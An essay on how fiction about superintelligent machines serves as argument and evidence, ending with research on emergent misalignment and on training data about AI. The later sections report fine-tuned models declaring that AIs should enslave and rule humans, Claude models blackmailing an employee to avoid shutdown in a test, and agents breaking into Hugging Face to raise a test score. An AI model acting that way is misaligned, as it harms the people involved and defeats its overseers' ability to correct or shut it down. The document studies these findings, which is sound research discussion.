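None of these minds both despises people and leaves them alone, though the one in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) comes close. It is an American military computer that loses interest in war, lectures on how badly evolution designed human beings, and then stops speaking to them.

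### What a story can be used for

People can cite these stories for several purposes, and a given story may be useful for only some of them.

One coherent case, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute a claim about every possible mind. If the description of Micromégas is coherent, a mind far more intelligent than ours need not dominate us. The humanoids similarly refute the claim that a being must despise people to take away their freedom. But neither story can refute a claim about what *most* superintelligences would do, or what the first one people build is likely to do.

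A story can also illustrate an argument. The reasoning about instrumental goals is harder to follow than HAL's reason for locking Bowman out in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the film isn't a reason to believe the argument, which would be just as good if Kubrick had never made it. The evidence has to come from real systems, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Stories can help people work out what they value. In both the Culture and Underhill's town, machines do all the necessary work and people could not overrule them. But the humanoids in Underhill's town won't let anybody drive a car, whereas in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) a Culture woman called Fal goes climbing, falls, and lies on a mountain in pain for a day. A reader who would happily live in the Culture but not in Underhill's town may care more about being allowed to take risks than about who has the final say. That reader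 could check this by imagining the Culture without its parties and extra centuries of life, since those may have been the attraction.

Finally, people use stories as forecasts, but stories are useless for this, because showing that something could happen doesn't make it more likely than any other possibility. The *Terminator* films would be just as coherent if every machine people ever built turned out to be docile, and so would Banks's novels if every superintelligence turned out to be a killer.

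### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent most of his career warning about superintelligence, but he objects when people respond by bringing up *The Terminator*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he says they treat the film like a case from history, even though they don't believe it is true. When he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet much like ours.

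One difference between a story and a forecast is that a forecaster can say "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft, holding a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. To write a readable novel, an author has to choose one weapon, then keep choosing details until the world is complete.

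All these choices make the story less likely to come true. Suppose a film about AI depends on ten details, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. Most films contain far more than ten details, many of them much less likely than 80 per cent. But the audience remembers the film under a single title, which makes it seem like a single possibility.

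Yudkowsky makes the same point in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible futures and one of them is *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, it takes 98 bits to narrow the futures down to four and two more to pick out the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find a possibility that deserves attention, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

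Yudkowsky also caught himself making the mistake. During a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people more intelligent, somebody mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has such a link but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of somebody who had never existed. The example showed only that Vinge had chosen to write Blumenthal that way. Yudkowsky allowed that this choice might be weak evidence if it reflected what Vinge really expected.

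We can work out how little. Suppose you think it equally likely that superintelligent machines would be dangerous or safe, and then you see a film about dangerous ones. Your new estimate should be

P(dangerous | film) = P(film | dangerous) / [P(film | dangerous) + P(film | safe)]

You might start with a 50 per cent estimate that intelligent machines will be dangerous, and then see a film about killer robots. If the studio was 90 per cent likely to make the film whether the machines were going to be dangerous or safe, because audiences enjoy killer robots, your estimate stays at 50 per cent. A well-informed writer, though, might be slightly less likely to write the film if the machines were going to be safe. If the probability of the film was 90 per cent with dangerous machines and 80 per cent with safe ones, your estimate rises to about 53 per cent. That increase comes from trusting the writer's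 judgement, which she could have stated without telling a story.

### What authors need from their machines

An author decides what a fictional mind wants, usually for reasons unrelated to forecasting. The kindness of the Minds in Banks's Culture and the hostility of Skynet are therefore not findings about machines. Banks told Roberts that he first thought of the Culture because he had invented a brilliant warrior called Zakalwe, wanted him on the side of the good guys, and needed good guys who would employ someone like him. Cameron has said that *The Terminator* grew out of a feverish dream about a metal skeleton coming out of a fire. The plot required someone to send the skeleton, and Skynet fills that role.

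Plots also need conflict. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly dies out without warning, though this may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win. Skynet has to be frightening, but also ineffective enough that a few people can fight back with rifles. Anyone who took the films as a guide would overestimate both how much a superintelligence would hate us and our chances against it.

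Banks's novels also need conflict. He told Conyers that people in the Culture mostly have a wonderful time, but that this would be boring to read about, so he sets his stories at the edges, where there are explosions. Readers therefore see a lot of Special Circumstances and little ordinary life, which may make the Minds look more ruthless than they usually are. The novels must also give humans something important to do, so they probably exaggerate how useful humans would be to such machines.

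An author can make even a character's careful estimate look foolish. In *The Eve of the War*, an astronomer called Ogilvy puts the odds against anything manlike living on Mars at a million to one, and the Martians kill him a few chapters later. Ogilvy is wrong in the novel only because Wells wanted an invasion. He was right about the real Mars, where nobody has found any inhabitants.

Human writers also have to invent the thoughts of minds far more intelligent than their own. They can partly make up for this by spending a week on a reply that a Mind makes in a thousandth of a second, and by giving the Mind perfect foresight because they know how the book ends. But if they can't solve a problem themselves, they can only say that the Mind has solved it. Jacobs wonders why the Minds failed to foresee the Chelgrian war, and suggests that either Banks was careless or he meant that even Minds can't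 predict how people will behave in a conflict. We can't learn from the novel what a real superintelligence would have foreseen. Similarly, Skynet's plan of sending one assassin at a time reflects the film's budget and running time.

A story can also seem coherent when it isn't. In *Terminator 2*, engineers design the technology behind Skynet by studying a broken chip from a machine that Skynet will send back in time, so nobody ever comes up with the design. Philosophers disagree about whether such a loop is possible, but millions of people have followed the film without worrying about it. The Culture stories also leave something important unexplained. Banks told Conyers that he had so far resisted the urge to explain how the Culture came to combine such enormous power with such decency. Anyone who hopes that real machines will turn out like the Minds needs that explanation most.

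This last problem matters even if a story is only meant as a counterexample, because an impossible being can't be a counterexample. The best remedy is to remove everything the argument doesn't need. Banks's counterexample needs only a mind that is much more intelligent than humans, is fond of them and doesn't want to order them about. His Orbitals may well be impossible to build, as he admitted, but that wouldn't matter. A long series of novels can give readers more chances to find a contradiction in such a mind than a one-sentence description would. Banks's readers have found many reasons to doubt that his humans are free, but these are objections to living in the Culture and don't show that a mind can't be both brilliant and fond of people.

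The other objections are weaker against a fictional case used as a counterexample. A claim about every possible mind has to cover the ones people make up, so it doesn't matter that Voltaire simply decided what Micromégas would want. But a fictional case can't support a forecast, because the author was free to decide what the character would want.

### Fictions as thought experiments

Philosophers can hardly object to fictional cases in general, since they often use invented ones themselves, such as the man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. In *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002), Noël Carroll argues that if philosophers can learn about concepts from invented examples, readers can learn about them from literature. He adds that novels often help by showing several characters who have some virtue to different degrees. Comparing the humanoids with the Minds works in much the same way.

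Catherine Elgin goes further in *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014), arguing that fiction can give us insight into the real world. She compares it with laboratory experiments, which are also artificial. A chemist purifies a substance to show one of its properties clearly, although hardly anything outside the laboratory is so pure. Similarly, a novelist arranges events so that we notice something ordinary life obscures. One of Elgin's examples comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote about *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes it is his duty to return Jim, an escaped slave, to his owner, but he feels too much sympathy for Jim to do it. A reader can learn from this that sympathy and moral conviction can conflict, and that the conviction may be the one that is wrong.

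Elgin and Yudkowsky don't really contradict each other. Elgin was not writing about AI, and she doesn't think a novel shows how often something happens. A reader of *Huckleberry Finn* learns what to look for, and then has to look at real people to see whether it is there.

But most readers of *Huckleberry Finn* already know a great deal about people, which helps them judge whether Huck's behaviour rings true. Nobody has ever met anything like a Mind, so if Banks had made the Minds cruel or bored, readers would have had no experience to show he was wrong. They can judge his human characters much better, by asking whether they themselves would feel humiliated if any Mind could write better music than they could, or would soon stop thinking about it. Banks thought that people in the Culture would write music for pleasure because they would have nothing to prove. Fiction about superior minds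 is therefore a better guide to how people would feel about living with them than to the minds' attitude towards people.

### Parables about AI

Yudkowsky has since told many stories himself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, contains several parables, and some critics have complained that these take the place of evidence. In one of them, gods compete by designing animals. One god makes an ape with a slightly larger brain and claims that it will do very well. The others find this ridiculous because the ape has no claws and hardly any fur.

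The parable illustrates quite effectively how someone who had never seen what intelligence can do might underestimate it. It also refutes the idea that a creature can't become powerful unless it looks dangerous at the start. But it is convincing only because humans did come to dominate other animals, so any evidence in it comes from history. It doesn't show whether machines will be to us what we are to tigers, which is what Yudkowsky's opponents doubt.

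Like Ogilvy, the doubting gods look foolish because the reader already knows how things turned out. One could as easily write a parable about a god who makes the octopus and tells the others that it will soon rule the sea, because it can open jars, escape from tanks and use tools with its eight arms. The other gods laugh at him too, and this time they are right. A reader who knew only the two parables could not tell which one AI resembled.

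The book also tells a longer story, about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky's own objection from 2007 applies to this story as much as to *The Terminator*, because each of its many details makes it less likely to come true. He and Soares acknowledge that real events would not follow this path. They think an ending can be predictable even when the path to it isn't, just as someone who drops an ice cube into hot water knows it will melt but can't say where each molecule will go.

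This is a fair reply, because a forecast of the ending can be right even if some details are wrong. But we know that ice melts in hot water because we have seen it happen many times. Nobody has seen what happens to humans when someone builds a superintelligence, so confidence about the ending has to come from the arguments about goals and power. Sable helps readers imagine what those arguments imply if they are good, but if they are bad, the story is no more evidence of danger than Banks's novels are of safety.

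Dismissing the danger because it sounds like science fiction would be just as much of a mistake. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun told people not to fear the Terminator, but their case depends on the reasons they gave for thinking that machines would have no wish to dominate. In 1865, Jules Verne published a novel in which three men set off for the Moon from Florida, as three men did in 1969. But Verne fired his travellers out of an enormous cannon, which would have killed them at once. His novel was the wrong kind of evidence for concluding either that people would reach the Moon or that they wouldn't.

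## How fiction shapes people and AI systems

A story can affect the future even if it is a poor guide to what will happen. Verne's novel about a cannon shot to the Moon may have helped people get there. Hermann Oberth, one of the founders of rocketry, read it over and over as a boy. Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, traced his interest in space to *The War of the Worlds*. Stories about superior machines might change what the public fears and what engineers try to build. They might also change how AI systems behave, since many learn from text that includes these stories.

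### The public

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then have no use for one another. Finally, they hope to use AI to dominate others, but fear that it will turn against them.

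*Scary Robots*, a survey of the British public published in the same year, asked people about these eight ideas. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, made more people excited than concerned. When asked to describe AI, a quarter of respondents thought it meant robots. Films are a likely source of that belief, since most people have used software that contains AI but few have encountered a robot.

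But a survey like this can't show that stories caused the fears, because film-makers also choose subjects that already frighten audiences. To test whether stories cause them, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch a film about hostile machines or something else, then compare their opinions some weeks later. The fears also don't show that people think intelligence itself makes machines malicious. Despite decades of films about Skynet, Myers and Everett's participants expected a highly intelligent AI system to be more moral.

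Officials also draw on fiction. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says that a 100-page US Navy report cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. She points out that Asimov invented the laws as a storytelling device. They are an odd thing for a navy to rely on, because many of his plots depend on the laws going wrong.

### The people who build AI

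Several people who run technology companies have praised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects their remarks. Elon Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Jeff Bezos called Banks a huge personal favourite when Amazon was trying to adapt the novels for television, and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the series as "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning one after people have built AI with human-level general intelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy".

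Critics say these readers have misunderstood the books. The journalist Constance Grady finds Banks an odd choice for billionaires, because he was a socialist who hated the super-rich, and the Culture has no money. The novelist Charles Stross complains that technology billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. His complaint fits grim novels about corporate power better than Banks's books, because Banks meant the Culture to be a good place to live. Grady's objection is stronger, though a reader can admire the Minds without sharing Banks's views on property.

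Boucher and McAvan think the novels are partly to blame. The books make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, and Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, does harm for a greater good. Both ideas could appeal to an executive who expects his products to cause upheaval now and abundance later. Boucher and McAvan think the novels supply a ready-made vision that helps to justify what the companies are doing, but they don't claim that such people are simply trying to make the novels come true.

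It is hard to tell how much the novels have influenced anyone's decisions. Musk named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after Culture ships, but SpaceX would have needed the platforms anyway. Amodei's remark is more revealing because he uses a novel to support a claim about the world. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh beats the emperor of a cruel society at its own game, and Amodei takes this to illustrate how the Culture's values can win. But Banks chose that outcome, so it isn't evidence that those values would win in reality.

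### Bad code and talk of ruling the world

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered by accident that a language model can start talking like a villain after training that has nothing to do with villains. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they gave GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, a short extra course of training, called fine-tuning. The training data was 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the example never mentioned.

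The retrained model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked for three philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs are "inherently superior to humans", that they should enslave humans, and that they should rule the world. This short answer combines a low ranking of humans, a call to dominate them and a claim of a right to rule. Betley and colleagues named the effect "emergent misalignment". ("Misaligned" here means at odds with human values and intentions.)

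Most of the retrained model's answers were still harmless. It gave malicious ones about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. When the researchers asked for inspiring AI systems from science fiction, the retrained model named hostile ones such as Skynet, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Futurism reports that it also praised the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which kills everyone except five people it keeps alive to torture.

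Other narrow training had similar effects. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, and got malicious answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues produced the effect with lists of numbers that have sinister associations, such as 666. But flawed code did not produce the effect when each request included an innocent reason for wanting the flaws, such as a class on computer security.

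### Did the model learn to play a villain?

Evans thinks the model is most likely playing a role, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can imitate many characters, and fine-tuning may change which one it imitates.

A rough calculation shows how flawed code could have this effect. Suppose the model starts out answering as a helpful assistant 98 per cent of the time, as a careless programmer 1 per cent of the time and as a villain 1 per cent of the time. The assistant supplies flawed code without a warning once in every thousand requests, and the other two do so half the time. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a villain wrote a given piece of flawed code is

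P(villain | flawed code) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 46 per cent

The careless programmer is just as likely as the villain to have written the code, and the chance that the helpful assistant wrote it has fallen to 9 per cent. But if the user wants flawed code for a class, the assistant will supply it as readily as the others, so the code gives no clue about who wrote it, and the chance that it was the assistant stays at 98 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real training doesn't apply Bayes's rule to a list of characters. But if something like this happens, training a model to write the villain's bad code would also make it express his opinions about humanity.

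In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, or "features", to find features that had become more active after the bad training. The feature that most strongly controlled the malicious answers, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models made malicious answers much rarer. Training on only 120 examples of secure code also removed nearly all the malicious answers.

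These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed with it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four smaller models. Strengthening a single feature in one model made 62 per cent of its answers malicious, compared with at most 35 per cent after bad training. Strengthening a feature in another model produced the declaration "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Randomly chosen features almost never had such effects.

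Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and control, and much sarcastic opinion. This suggests that the villain comes from human writing, but fine-tuning models on similar pages, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, did not reliably make them malicious. The highest rate was under 5 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time.

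Training had a clearer effect when another AI system wrote new questions and answers on the same themes. The largest model then gave malicious answers 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when the themes came from random web pages. So both the themes and the question-and-answer form matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model may already be able to represent a villain, and that the questions and answers teach it to act as that villain when it is the assistant. They also point out that the web pages were a stand-in for the models' real training text, which isn't public, and that a feature can respond to a page without having been learned from similar pages.

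Giordani (2025) instead argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The two explanations are also compatible, because even if fine-tuning wears away safety training, the model must have learned its malicious answers from somewhere, and human writing is the obvious source.

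The rates are uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different automatic judges and scoring rules and got rates of misalignment between 3.7 and 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Unusual training may therefore produce a rate of 5 or 6 per cent even when its content is harmless. Rates of 20 or 35 per cent are harder to explain this way.

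### Training on good and bad examples

Fine-tuning comes after a model has learned from most of its text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed that earlier text. They built four language models, small by current standards, which differed only in what they had learned about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including fiction about machines such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total.

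The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI system had to decide whether its successor should follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in only some of the dilemmas.

| What the model learned from | Bad choices in dilemmas the documents covered | Bad choices in other dilemmas |
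|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary discussion of AI apparently made the models worse. Adding more bad examples made only a small difference in familiar dilemmas and none in unfamiliar ones, while adding good examples helped a lot in both. All four models then had the same further training, and the researchers told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. After that, the model with good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, so exposure to bad examples doesn't simply make a model worse.

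The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the researchers also removed news and research on AI safety. To test stories separately, they rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include kindly machines, giving Huckleberry Finn a "happy and steadfast AI companion", but these stories helped much less than the documents about difficult decisions. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because most of a novel is about other things. They also acknowledge that choosing between two options is much simpler than real work, and that they could train each model only once, so chance may have affected the results.

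Anthropic has had more success with stories. In one of its tests, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude models released in 2025 sometimes blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had covered conversations but hardly any tasks in which it acted by itself. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI character to do, an expectation it "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

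To change these expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that other stories had caused the bad behaviour. Anthropic claimed more in its public statements than in its technical post. *Ars Technica*'s report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, quotes the company as saying that the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

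The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test. But Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test, so their scores are less impressive. Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

It isn't clear why stories worked for Anthropic and not for Tice and colleagues. Tice and colleagues used about 880 million tokens (words or parts of words) of rewritten fiction, while Anthropic saw an improvement with 14 million, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. One difference is that Anthropic's stories described the AI character's reasons. In another Anthropic experiment, training on examples in which the model made the right choice reduced bad behaviour from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples that also discussed its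 values reduced it to about 3 per cent. Anthropic's models were also more capable. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what makes a story help.

### Text or intelligence?

In these experiments, the models' answers and choices changed far more than their intelligence did. Training GPT-4o on flawed code led it to write that machines should enslave people, but didn't make it much more intelligent. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model with good examples averaged 45 per cent on tests of general ability after its further training, and the ordinary model averaged 49 per cent. This small difference is unlikely to explain why the first model made bad choices so much less often.

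When a model expresses contempt for humans or a wish to rule them, it may be imitating characters that people invented, so we shouldn't assume that its intelligence led it to that view. Alexander Turner calls one version of this "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which people write that AI systems will be hostile and systems that learn from this writing behave that way.

Intelligence might still play a part. After the same training, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave malicious answers less often than the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. Evans suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable. A model may need some intelligence to recognise that code is harmful and to work out what sort of character would write it. But a model doesn't have to be very large to be vulnerable. Vetter and colleagues got malicious answers from quite small models 17 to 35 per cent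 of the time.

The explanation also remains unproven. The most direct test would be to train a large model on text without domineering villains, then see whether training it on flawed code still made it talk like one. Vetter and colleagues could not afford to run such a test. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good AI did not protect models from emergent misalignment. This counts against the idea that stories about AI are the main source of the problem. Human writing more broadly could still play a role, because even without stories about HAL, a model's training text would probably include human villains such as Iago and Stalin.

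Better stories also would not remove other reasons to seek power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to improve a test score, a goal an AI can have without imitating a villain. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A model that is only playing a part can still do harm if it has real tools.

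This doesn't mean that people should stop writing about dangerous machines. Removing most discussion of AI helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well. Developers can add these examples late, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them in the last 1 per cent of initial training.
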